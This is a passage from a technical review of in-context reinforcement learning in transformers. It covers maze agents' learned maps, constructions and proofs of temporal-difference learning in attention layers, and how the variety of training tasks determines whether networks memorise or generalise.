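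above horizontal, so the agent moves right. Repeating the calculation after each move brings it to the goal in five moves, which is the minimum, and it does not matter whether it has visited the cells along the way.

The first layer appears to do most of the linking, since memory tokens there attended mainly to memories of nearby places. Attention in the second layer reached further across the grid. The masking results indicate that the second layer computes the angle, because that is where the network needed access to memories near the agent and the goal. Fang and Rajan identified these stages from several indirect tests and did not trace the full calculation through the network's weights.

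Fang and Rajan could also decode positions and angles from the memory tokens themselves, so a memory holds more than the step it recorded. They describe this as caching, in which the network does part of the calculation while it processes the record and stores the results in the memories, where the query token can access them.

### How the agent climbs a tree

Caching matters more in the tree mazes, where an angle would be of no use. The path from the root, at the top of the complete tree, to the rewarded leaf takes six moves. The agent has to choose the correct child only at the six nodes where these moves begin. Almost everywhere else it should return to the parent. Repeating that move always brings it to the path to the reward, because the root is on that path.

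The agent seems to have learned this rule:

1. While processing the record, it works backwards from the reward and marks the memories that lie on the path between the root and the goal.
2. When it has to act, it looks for a marked memory that involves its current node.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action that leads towards the goal. Otherwise it goes to the parent.

When the record contained no reward, the agent usually chose the parent, except at the root, which has none. Decoding also showed whether a memory lay on the path. It became accurate first for the memories closest to the reward and furthest from it, and in later layers for those in between. The distant ones are easy to rule out, since no node on the path is more than six steps from the reward. For those in between, the network has to connect several recorded steps, which would explain why it needed more layers.

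The strongest evidence comes from a stricter form of masking. When Fang and Rajan let the query token in the last layer attend only to memories of the agent's current node, the agent's decisions at nodes on the path did not get worse. Allowing only memories of steps along the path, whether towards the goal or away from it, did not harm the decisions either, but allowing only memories of steps off the path made them worse. The earlier layers must therefore have identified which steps lay on the path.

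Steps away from the goal are useful only if the agent can reverse them. If it once went from a node to its parent, it must choose the correct child, left or right, to return. The decoder recovered this reverse action accurately from the memory tokens. Reversal is especially useful in a tree because the only way out of the rewarded leaf is back up the path. Each memory can draw only on earlier ones, so the network cannot mark a step recorded before the first reward, but it can mark the new steps recorded on the way back up.

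Q-learning lacks this ability because it passes value back only along moves that have led towards a reward. It did about as well as the transformer from nodes that appeared in the record only before a reward, but worse from nodes that appeared only after the last reward.

### Recall on an inferred map

The shortcuts rule out replay in the grid, and the reversed steps rule out the simplest form of replay in the trees. The agents do recall where the reward was, as in Marks's two-part rule for Dark Room. But a Dark Room agent receives its coordinates with every observation, while the grid agent must work out its position from a record of meaningless codes before it can use the reward's location.

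That additional step is task inference. In the grids, the actions always had the same effects and the layout never changed, so each new task was the same grid with different codes and perhaps a different goal. The standard map that Fang and Rajan decoded is what we would expect if the network had stored this layout and learned from the context which code belongs to which cell. In the trees, the agent could learn less in advance because branches could be missing, but every maze was still a tree with its reward at a leaf.

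Neither algorithm is a general learning rule, because both depend on the geometry of the training mazes. An agent that moves in the direction of the goal would get stuck behind a wall, and going back to the parent has no clear meaning in a maze with loops. It is also unclear how the grid agent would perform if its controls were rewired. It might adapt if it infers the effect of each action from the context, but if those effects are stored in its weights, it would build the wrong map from the record. Fang and Rajan trained a separate network for each kind of maze and did not test either on a different kind. A training set with walls, loops and changing controls might have produced a different algorithm.

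They conclude that the agents' strategies fall outside the usual division of reinforcement learning into model-free methods, which learn the values of states or actions, and model-based methods, which plan with a model of the environment. By contrast, earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues in 2016, inferred a kind of model-based planning from the behaviour of trained agents. Part of the disagreement is about when planning takes place. The network marks the path backwards from the reward, which resembles a planner's search, but it does this while reading the record. A map of the grid is also a model of the environment in the ordinary sense. The tests are evidence against planning at the query token, but they do not rule out planning in advance.

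The experiments also don't test how well these agents would explore, which is a major part of reinforcement learning. Random walks supplied the records, so the agents never had to decide where to look for a reward. This makes it easier to interpret how they use their memories, and it protects them from self-delusion. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes recurrent agents that explored random ten-by-ten mazes themselves, taking long routes at first and much shorter ones later. The paper acknowledges that fast success over repeated trials cannot show whether an agent has memorised patterns or represents the space.

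### Maps in other transformers

Training a model on navigation does not always give it an internal map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, without rewards. The models worked on four-by-four grids whose cells had new two-letter names each time. One version learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another learned to write out the shortest path between two cells after reading a walk that visited every cell once.

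The researchers then erased the network's activity for all the direction words it had read, such as "NORTH", and repeated this at each layer. When they asked the random-walk model to complete loops of four to 12 moves, it almost always failed if they erased the directions in an early layer, but always succeeded if they waited until the eighth. By then it had combined the directions into a map and no longer needed them. The shortest-path model improved only gradually as they moved the erasure to later layers, so it seems to have kept using the directions themselves.

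The random-walk model also transferred better. It chose valid next steps 98.3% of the time on five-by-five grids. The shortest-path model was perfect on problems like those it was trained on, but solved only 3.6% of paths from edge to edge on the larger grid. Further training with random walks as context improved its results, but it still depended on the directions.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, arguing that random walks encourage a map and shortest paths encourage narrower methods. Fang and Rajan's grid agent complicates this explanation because it built a map even though it learned to predict the best moves towards a goal. However, its contexts were random walks, and its neighbouring cells had similar codes, whereas the two-letter names used by Baumgartner and colleagues gave no clue to position. The two projects differ in too many ways to show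 which difference mattered.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave large language models short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked how Alice and Carol were related. They spliced together internal activity from different prompts to find out how the models stored the answer. The models seemed mainly to store each link separately and combine the links only when a question required it, without placing everyone in a single coordinate system. The tree agent, by contrast, marked the whole path before the query arrived. It could do this because every query in its training was about the way to the reward, whereas a user can ask a language model about any pair of relatives.

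## Proofs that a transformer can learn values in its forward pass

Fang and Rajan found little sign of value learning in their maze agents. That result concerns two trained networks and leaves open whether a transformer could learn values from its context. Since 2024, several groups have proved that one can by writing down weights for a small transformer and showing that its forward pass applies a standard reinforcement learning update to the transitions in its context.

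Three claims are easy to confuse here:

1. *Suitable weights exist.* Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a simplified form of attention.
2. *The weights minimise a natural training loss.* Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved this in the limit of infinite depth.
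3. *Training reaches the weights.* Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved this for networks that start close to the right weights and learn by imitating a known algorithm.

### Temporal-difference learning

The value of a state is the discounted return that an agent can expect from there if it keeps to a given policy. Estimating values for a fixed policy, or policy evaluation, involves no choice of actions. One way to do it is to finish many runs and average their returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, corrects the estimate $V$ after every step:

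$$\delta_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t)\leftarrow V(S_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Suppose the estimated values of the current and next states are 2 and 5, the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next value is 5.5, so the TD error $\delta_t$ is 3.5 and the current state's estimate rises from 2 to 2.35.

When there are many states, a program can describe each one by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, its features, and estimate its value as $w^\top\phi(s)$. TD learning then adjusts the vector $w$. Averaged over $n$ recorded transitions, with $\phi_j$ for the features of the $j$th state, one update is

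$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1}+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_l^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j.$$

The vector $w$ describes the current task and changes as the program learns. It is separate from the transformer's own weights, which stay fixed.

### How one layer performs one update

Linear attention leaves out softmax, the step in ordinary attention that converts relevance scores into positive weights that sum to one. A linear layer instead multiplies each position's content by its raw score, which may be negative, and adds up the results.

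Wang and colleagues give each recorded transition a token with three parts: $\phi_j$, $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$, and a slot $y_j$ that initially holds the reward $R_{j+1}$. A query token holds the features $\phi_q$ of the state to evaluate and zeros elsewhere. With the right weights, a linear attention layer changes each slot by

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j} y_j\,\phi_j^\top(\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i).$$

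This is a TD update in disguise. Suppose every slot $y_j$ holds the TD error of its transition under the current $w_l$. That is true at the start, because $w_0=0$ makes the TD error equal to the reward. The sum $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j y_j\phi_j$ is then exactly $w_{l+1}-w_l$, and the slot becomes

$$y_i+(w_{l+1}-w_l)^\top(\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i)=R_{i+1}+\gamma w_{l+1}^\top\phi_{i+1}-w_{l+1}^\top\phi_i,$$

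which is the TD error under the new estimate. The next layer can therefore repeat the operation, and $L$ layers perform $L$ updates. In the query token the next-state part is zero, so its slot ends up holding $-w_L^\top\phi_q$, the predicted value with its sign reversed. The network never stores $w$ itself.

Depth matters because each update carries information back by only one transition. In an example loop, state A leads to B without reward, and B leads back to A with a reward of 1. Each state has its own feature, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and $\alpha/n$ is 1.

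| Layers | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| True value | 0.667 | 1.333 |

A one-layer network performs TD learning only in a trivial sense. Its estimate starts at zero, so the next state has no effect on the result and the layer relates features only to immediate rewards.

### What training found

To test whether training produces the construction, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer to predict values in 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. All layers shared the same weights, and training could change all of them. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction, up to scaling. The same architecture can also implement the residual gradient method, which is related to TD but also adjusts the estimate for the next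 state, yet training produced TD.

TD did not emerge when the researchers kept either the features or the chain's dynamics the same in every task.

Their theorem about training is much weaker than this experimental result. It covers only a single layer, which, as noted, does not need the next state. It identifies a set of weights such that, if training follows the average update, weights that enter the set never leave it. They did not prove that training reaches the set.

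### Weights that leave training at rest

The 2025 paper extended the theory to many layers. Wang and colleagues studied a loss that measures the average step TD training would take from weights $\theta$:

$$J(\theta)=\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \hat v_\theta(S)\right]\right\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat v_\theta(S)$ is the network's prediction for state $S$ and $\delta$ is the TD error of that prediction. If $J$ is zero, training has no average tendency to move. They proved that $J$ tends to zero at the TD weights as the number of layers grows, and since $J$ cannot be negative, these weights are a global minimiser in that limit. Other weights might be minimisers too.

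The proof multiplies two bounds. The average TD error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$, while the gradient grows no faster than $L^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ignoring constants, the leading term $\gamma^L(L^2+L)/2$ is about 20 at 30 layers and falls to 0.13 only at 100 layers, so the theorem guarantees little about networks of ordinary depth.

It also assumes that all layers share their weights, that most of the weights are fixed at zero, and that the prompt lists every state once together with the true probabilities of what follows it. This last assumption replaces experience with a complete description of the task. Each layer then computes

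$$v_{l+1}=r+\gamma P v_l,$$

where $r$ lists the rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities. This is textbook dynamic programming, and with enough layers it gives the true values. Nothing about the task remains to be inferred, so the ideal Bayesian predictor that Ortega and colleagues described would give the same answers. The theorem cannot explain why a network with limited evidence would prefer TD to inferring which familiar task it faces.

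Wang and colleagues trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 tasks, in 20 runs, using two methods: temporal-difference (TD) learning and Monte Carlo, which pushes predictions towards returns sampled from complete episodes. Both methods produced the weights that implement TD, so the network had not simply copied the algorithm that trained it. On new tasks, where the context contained sampled transitions instead of complete descriptions, prediction errors fell as the context grew.

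### Repeating the update by writing it down

A network can also repeat an update without extra layers by writing out its intermediate results and reading them back, which is called chain of thought in language models. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-layer linear transformer that performs exactly one batch TD update at each step and appends the new estimate $w_k$ to its context.

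They analysed contexts that contain a single sampled trajectory from a task with unknown dynamics. Let $\mathcal L(w)$ measure how far the estimated values are from being consistent with one another and with the rewards, as far as the features allow. For a small enough step size and a long enough trajectory, with high probability,

$$\mathcal L(w_k)\le C\left[\left(1-\frac{\alpha\mu}{2}\right)^k\mathcal L(w_0)+\varepsilon^2\right],$$

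where $C$ and $\mu$ are positive constants that depend on the task. The first term shrinks geometrically as the network writes more steps. The second comes from having limited data, and falls roughly as $d/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ transitions. Further thinking therefore helps only until the context's information runs out.

Xie and colleagues also proved that these weights minimise a training loss as the number of steps goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that all training trajectories come from one task, so it does not explain why varied tasks should favour a general update. They did not prove that training reaches these weights, but they supported the claim with an experiment using 5,000 tasks, 16 written steps and 10 runs, in which a network whose weights were all trainable learned a pattern close to the construction.

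The context need not keep every transition. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the first $L$ TD estimates depend on the record only through the vectors

$$\hat r,\quad \gamma\hat P\hat r,\quad \dots,\quad (\gamma\hat P)^{L-1}\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record. The smallest context that reproduces all these estimates exactly needs one token for each independent vector in this list, however long the record was. In the loop of A and B, two tokens would be enough for a million transitions. A network that had compressed its record in this way could go on learning values after the original transitions were gone.

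### When training provably arrives

The strongest results about training come from imitating a known algorithm, called the teacher. Liang and Lai trained a one-layer linear transformer to output the new $w$ that the teacher would compute from the same transitions. One teacher was SARSA, which applies TD to the values of actions and uses the action the agent takes next. Another was an actor-critic method, which learns a policy alongside the values.

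They proved that if the network starts close enough to the correct weights and the training tasks are varied enough, gradient training converges at an exponential rate to weights that reproduce the teacher's update. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and does not cover a network that starts far from the correct weights.

In practice, small random starting values worked. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the relevant weights matched the theory with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new tasks, the network's returns closely followed the teacher's. The same frozen SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task, which is structured differently from the random training tasks. This is better evidence of a general rule than success on another random task.

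However, the network relied on an outside program to store the current $w$, use it to choose actions, add random exploration and supply the next batch of transitions. For the actor-critic method, the program also calculated how each action's probability depended on the policy's parameters. When Liang and Lai left out this calculation and supplied raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact policy update.

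Zhao and colleagues proved convergence from any starting point, not just a nearby one, by changing the objective to an auxiliary loss defined directly on the few combinations of attention weights that matter. Their proof covers policy evaluation but not ordinary training of the whole network.

### Learning which action is best

SARSA evaluates the policy that produced the data. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so a transformer must compare the possible actions before it can compute the error.

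*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) does this with two layers. The first uses ordinary softmax attention to average the next actions' values $q_a$, with weights proportional to $e^{q_a/\tau}$. The second uses linear attention to make the update. A low temperature $\tau$ brings the average close to the maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 2, the average is 1.73 at $\tau=1$ and 1.99 at $\tau=0.2$.

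This precision makes training harder. Near the solution, the number of training steps needed in the worst case grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature $\tau$ multiplies it by 32. The proof again requires training to start near the correct weights, with a teacher to imitate. In experiments with 46.4 million training tasks per model, the network picked the same best action as Q-learning almost every time, and on new tasks it earned about as much reward as its teacher. But the prompt listed the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask selected which of them to compare for each transition.

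### Ordinary attention

Most working agents use softmax throughout. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, showed that softmax attention can implement a modified TD update for a fixed policy:

$$v_{l+1}(s)=v_l(s)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k^{(l)}K(S_{k-1},s).$$

Here $\delta_k^{(l)}$ is the TD error of the $k$th transition under the layer's current estimates. The weights $K$ sum to one and are larger for states that resemble $s$, so an error at one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

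The proof that this converges requires very selective attention. Each state must give more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention to visits to that same state, which is over 95% when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so states can share very little information. Even then, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer, so halving the error could take 14 layers or more. Actual networks may do better than the guarantee. When the researchers trained a three-layer network on 3,000 tasks, attention became more selective and the TD pattern appeared, with positive weights on the reward and the next value and a negative weight on the current value.

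### From a possible mechanism to a given agent

A transformer with TD weights has a general learning rule for predicting values, not a list of familiar tasks. Mathematical results about TD therefore apply to it on any task with suitable features, which is a stronger reason to expect generalisation than a rising return curve. Predicting values is only part of reinforcement learning, though, since an agent must also choose actions and decide where to explore.

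Matching an algorithm's outputs is weaker evidence than matching its weights. Sui, Tang and Chen (2026), in *PolicyAttention*, constructed a softmax transformer that improves a policy by the rule

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

which makes actions with higher values $Q$ more likely. They then trained a separate four-layer network with a loss designed for this rule. Summed over the available actions, its probabilities differed from the rule's by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.112 for the next closest rule they tested. Sui and colleagues nevertheless make no claim that training recovered their constructed circuit. A version trained only on reward achieved a lower error on the smallest tasks after 20 rounds, so following the rule closely and performing well are different things.

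The same caution applies even more to Algorithm Distillation and DPT agents. Researchers train them to predict actions, without arranging their context into features, discounted next features and rewards or fixing most of their weights at zero. In Dark Room, such an agent can succeed by remembering one rewarded cell, and nothing obvious in its training favors a chain of value updates instead. To show that a particular agent learns values in context, researchers would have to find the TD errors in its activations, change them, and check that its later choices shift as the TD update predicts.

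## How many training tasks it takes to generalise

The transformers trained on Boyan's chain learned TD updates only when both the features and the dynamics changed from task to task. With less variety, a network can do well more easily by storing the training tasks in its weights and using the context only to identify which one it faces. Its returns on those tasks will rise with practice, as a learner's would, but on a new task it can only behave as if it faced one of the old ones. This is the narrowest form of task inference, since it covers only the particular tasks seen in training and not the family they came from.

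### Two priors for the same coins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the narrow and the broad form as two predictors that differ only in their priors. Suppose that training used $D$ tasks $w_1,\dots,w_D$, drawn at random from a family with density $p(w)$. After reading the sequence $x_{<t}$, the memorising predictor averages over the tasks it has seen,

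$$M(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{i=1}^{D}P(w_i\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid w_i,x_{<t}),$$

and the generalising predictor averages over the whole family,

$$G(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\int p(w\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid w,x_{<t})\,dw.$$

For example, training might use only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7, from a family in which every bias is equally likely. If the context then shows five heads in ten tosses, this result is $(0.21/0.16)^5\approx 3.9$ times as likely with the second coin as with the first, so the memorising predictor gives the next toss a 0.60 chance of heads. The generalising predictor gives it a chance of $(5+1)/(10+2)=0.5$.

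The memorising predictor is closer to the truth if the coin is the familiar 0.7 one after an unlucky run, but more evidence makes the predictor worse if the coin is new and fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns almost all its probability to the 0.7 coin.

The gap closes as the number of training coins grows. Among 100 random coins, there is usually one whose bias is within 0.01 of a new coin's, so a network that had memorised them all would predict new coins well. Tasks that depend on many separate numbers are much harder to cover this way. For a typical ten-armed bandit, it would take about $10^{10}$ training bandits to find one whose payoffs are all within 0.05 of the new bandit's. In Dark Room, the 81 goals make up the whole task family, so the two predictors are the same.

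### From memorising to generalising

The controlled evidence on when networks switch between these predictors comes from experiments on urns, regression, classification and Markov chains. In all of them, a network predicts part of a sequence it did not generate, without taking any actions.

In the urn experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues fixed $D$ urns, each with its own proportions of eight types of ball. They repeatedly picked an urn, drew a sequence of balls with replacement, and trained a transformer to predict each ball from the ones before. The generalising predictor only has to count. After $n$ draws, of which $n_k$ were of type $k$, it gives that type a probability of $(n_k+1)/(n+8)$. The memorising predictor has to know all $D$ urns. The researchers also trained transformers on linear regression and on labelling noisy items, and placed each trained network $h$ on a scale between the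 two predictors:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. A network that matches $G$ scores 0 and one that matches $M$ scores 1.

In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalised at first, then began to memorise with further training on the same tasks.

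Wurgaft and colleagues use a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why the transformers generalised even though the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. Counting balls is simple, whereas memorising requires a record of every urn. Transformers favour the simpler solution early in training, but the lower loss counts for more as training goes on. A model of this trade-off with three free parameters predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights. It also predicted that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before memorising takes over. The number of tasks needed for generalisation therefore depends on the length of training.

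### A race between two circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked for the circuits behind the two solutions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

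The generalising networks used the induction head described earlier. The memorising networks instead pooled pairs of neighbouring states from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain was producing them. Later layers used that summary to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities.

Two thresholds separate the outcomes. Below the lower one, $K_1^*$, the memorising circuit forms first and the network never generalises well. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race. Above $K_1^*$, the generalising circuit takes the same time to form however many chains there are, so it presumably wins because memorising more chains takes longer. The network may still memorise later. The delay grows roughly as

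$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2},$$

so halving the distance to the upper threshold $K_2^*$ quadruples the time for which the network generalises. Beyond $K_2^*$ the network apparently cannot store the chains reliably, and it goes on generalising indefinitely. No experiment can run indefinitely, so the evidence for this threshold is partly an extrapolation from the delays. If a limit on storage does set it, a network with more capacity would need more tasks to stay above it.

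### Outside the region of the training tasks

A network that matches $G$ can handle new tasks from the family its training tasks came from. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when a network can also handle tasks outside that family. They used regression tasks in ten dimensions. In each task, a hidden vector $w$ of length 1 turns each input $x$ into an output $w^\top x$, and the network has to predict the last output in a context of 50 examples. The possible vectors form a sphere. The researchers trained the network only on those within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, which form a cap on the sphere, and tested it on the rest.

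With caps up to about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the outputs moved this change to about 135°.

The result is less dramatic than these angles suggest. Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. Training on half the sphere was not enough. Still, the furthest test tasks were at least 55° from any task in the 120° cap, so the networks could not have solved them by picking a similar training task.

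A perfect Bayesian predictor could not have solved these tasks either, because it gives no probability to tasks outside the cap it was trained on and can at most settle on the nearest one inside. The networks generalised further because they had not fitted their training distribution perfectly. Ortega and colleagues assume that a network reaches the minimum of the loss, which would confine it to its training family, but a real network may generalise beyond it.

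Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the cap across 12 sizes and the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Some networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Networks needed both many training tasks and a wide cap to succeed everywhere. But those trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, when the context held only a few examples.

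### Agents trained on random worlds

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, varied the number of tasks used to train a model that chooses actions. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces small worlds with numbered states and five actions. For each action in each state, it randomly sets where the action leads and what reward follows. It also makes the most valuable states exponentially hard to reach by random moves.

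The model is trained much like a DPT, with the best action as the target at every step. The records come from seven kinds of policy, including greedy play, Q-learning and perfect play, and each recorded action is tagged with the kind of policy that chose it. The tags let the model distinguish informed choices from uninformed ones, which addresses the problem behind self-delusion. The model did noticeably worse without the tags.

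Wang and colleagues made four datasets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 different 16-state worlds respectively. They measured how much the model reduced its initial prediction loss by reading the context.

| Training worlds | Loss removed, familiar worlds | Steps to remove 80% | Loss removed, new worlds | Steps to remove 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81% | About 900 | 17.9% | Never |
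| 1,000 | Over 65% | Not reached | 38.0% | Never |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 2,400 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | 5,200 | At least 84.8% | 5,100 |

A model trained on 100 worlds adapts quickly to a familiar world but barely at all to a new one, as a memoriser would. Adaptation to new worlds improves somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training worlds. With up to 10,000 worlds, too much training made performance on new worlds decline again, much as in the urn experiment.

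The model trained on 128,000 worlds needed almost six times as many steps to adapt to a familiar world as the model trained on 100. Wang and colleagues regard slow adaptation as a consequence of generality and recommend judging agents by their performance after a long context. On this evidence, an agent that improves within a few episodes may have memorised its tasks. However, the table measures predictions on recorded play, not the returns of agents collecting their own experience.

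They did measure returns for a larger model, OmniRL, trained on 512,000 sequences from worlds with 16 to 128 states. On a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for perfect play, it scored 95% in new 16-state worlds and 80% in new 128-state worlds. It also adapted to tasks that its generator had not produced:

| Task | OmniRL | Q-learning with an exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 91.7% after 2,800 steps | 89% after 31,100 |
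| Frozen Lake | 99.8% after 300 | 95.3% after 23,600 |
| Frozen Lake with slippery ice | 79.5% after 7,700 | 96% after 208,000 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 73.4% after 33,000 | 90.2% after 2 million |
| Five-armed bandit | 82.5% after 103 | 92.1% after 100 |

OmniRL usually learned much faster than Q-learning, but its final performance was lower on three of these five tasks. In its training worlds, the same action had a different effect in each state, so OmniRL had no stored skill of walking to a given cell. It had to learn from the record how to get there, so remembering where the reward was cannot explain its success in Dark Room. Rewired controls would not be unusual for it, because the effects of actions already varied in training.

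This is strong evidence of broad learning, but only in worlds that are small tables of states, actions and rewards, as Dark Room, Frozen Lake and the training worlds all are. OmniRL can take at most 128 states and five actions, so the researchers had to divide the pendulum's continuous motion into 60 states. OmniRL also needed suitably shaped rewards. One can describe it as inferring its task from an enormous family of tasks or as running a general learning rule for small, visible worlds, and on Ortega and colleagues' account there is no sharp line between the two.

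The kind of random world mattered as well as the number of worlds. Wang and colleagues trained another model on worlds from Garnet, an older generator whose worlds let random moves reach good states more easily. This model scored 87% to 99% in new Garnet worlds, 32% to 48% in AnyMDP worlds and 0% on the pendulum. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) later proposed adding structure to the random worlds by arranging 2 to 32 states in chains, grids or meshes, or with no geometry.

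### A million rulesets

Another approach is to generate tasks from a grammar of goals and rules. The best-known early example is DeepMind's AdaptiveAgent (AdA) of 2023, which trained on a very large range of tasks built with a commercial game engine and then adapted to new tasks within a few attempts. Pappalardo (2026) points out in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* that AdA's input included information about the goal and the rules, so it did not have to discover them from reward alone.

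XLand-MiniGrid rebuilds the idea as a fast grid world and usually hides the goal and the rules from the agent. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each task combines one goal from a fixed list with rules that change one object into another. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds. *ARM-FM* (2025) lists the goals, such as holding a certain object or standing directly below it, and the rules, such as replacing an object with a different one when the agent stands below it. Rules can form chains, so the agent may have to make an ingredient before making the object it needs.

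For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to record learning histories on 28,876 of these tasks. They also made a smaller dataset of 10,000 tasks without rules. They trained AD on each dataset and ran it for 500 episodes on 1,024 new tasks. Its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 with the smaller dataset and reached a similar level sooner with the larger one. The source agents had finished at about 0.9. They could not get DPT to adapt even on the simplest tasks, which they attribute to its difficulty with partial observability.

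More training tasks alone would probably not have closed AD's gap. AD also did poorly on its own training tasks when they involved long chains of rules, so the shortfall is not purely a failure to generalise. Some of the learning histories were poor examples of learning, because the source agents had prior training on other tasks and often started with high returns.

Pappalardo used far more tasks, with 900,000 rulesets for training and 100,000 for testing. A second network replaced the training tasks' own goals with moderately difficult ones, such as changing how many objects of each type were on the grid. Over 30 episodes on new tasks, the agent's average return rose by up to a factor of three. But in two of the three versions of the benchmark, it earned nothing on 60% of the tasks. Ten thousand tasks were enough in AnyMDP's 16-state worlds, but 900,000 were not here, where the agent has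 a partial view and may never find a reward to learn from.

### What "held-out" can mean

All these researchers tested on held-out tasks, but the tasks were new in different respects.

| New in the test | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's position | The 20 reserved goals in Dark Room | Map, controls and reward rule |
| The map or the body | A simulated walker with different limbs | What earns reward |
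| The combination of rules | A new XLand-MiniGrid ruleset | Every type of goal and rule |
| The kind of goal or rule | Crouching, after training only on walking | At most some movements and general habits of learning |

Success on 20 reserved goals, the test that *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) also uses, is evidence against memorising but not against recall. An agent that had strictly memorised its training goals would give the reserved ones no probability and never look for them. A new XLand-MiniGrid ruleset is harder, because the agent has to discover which known rules apply and in what order. Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks share the same overall structure, a tree with the goal at its root. An agent could infer its place in that tree and still be unable to handle a rule of another type.

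The number of tasks is a poor measure of this kind of breadth. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 versions of a two-legged walker with different limbs, joints and friction, but always rewarded walking forward, so the agents never had to work out which behaviour was rewarded. The agent that followed rewards as RL² does could walk with new bodies, but it did not respond when the researchers rewarded walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch.

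Even a new goal position can be hard for an agent to reach if it lies outside the region used in training. In another experiment by Grigsby and colleagues, the agent had to reach a hidden goal while wind pushed it off course, and none of the training goals were in one quarter of the area. The RL²-style agent did well on new goals in the other three quarters but much worse in the excluded quarter. The version that fitted a reward vector by regression did far better in the excluded quarter, and kept improving for more than 20 episodes even though it had trained on only three per task.

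An agent can also score highly after training on few tasks if the held-out tasks are similar to them. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a DPT with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including driving, heating control and robotics, and tested it on 46 others from the same domains. Given demonstrations, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's score in four domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well without demonstrations. But many of the held-out tasks were variations on training tasks, and the model cannot run in an entirely new domain because it needs separate input and output networks for each format of observations and actions.

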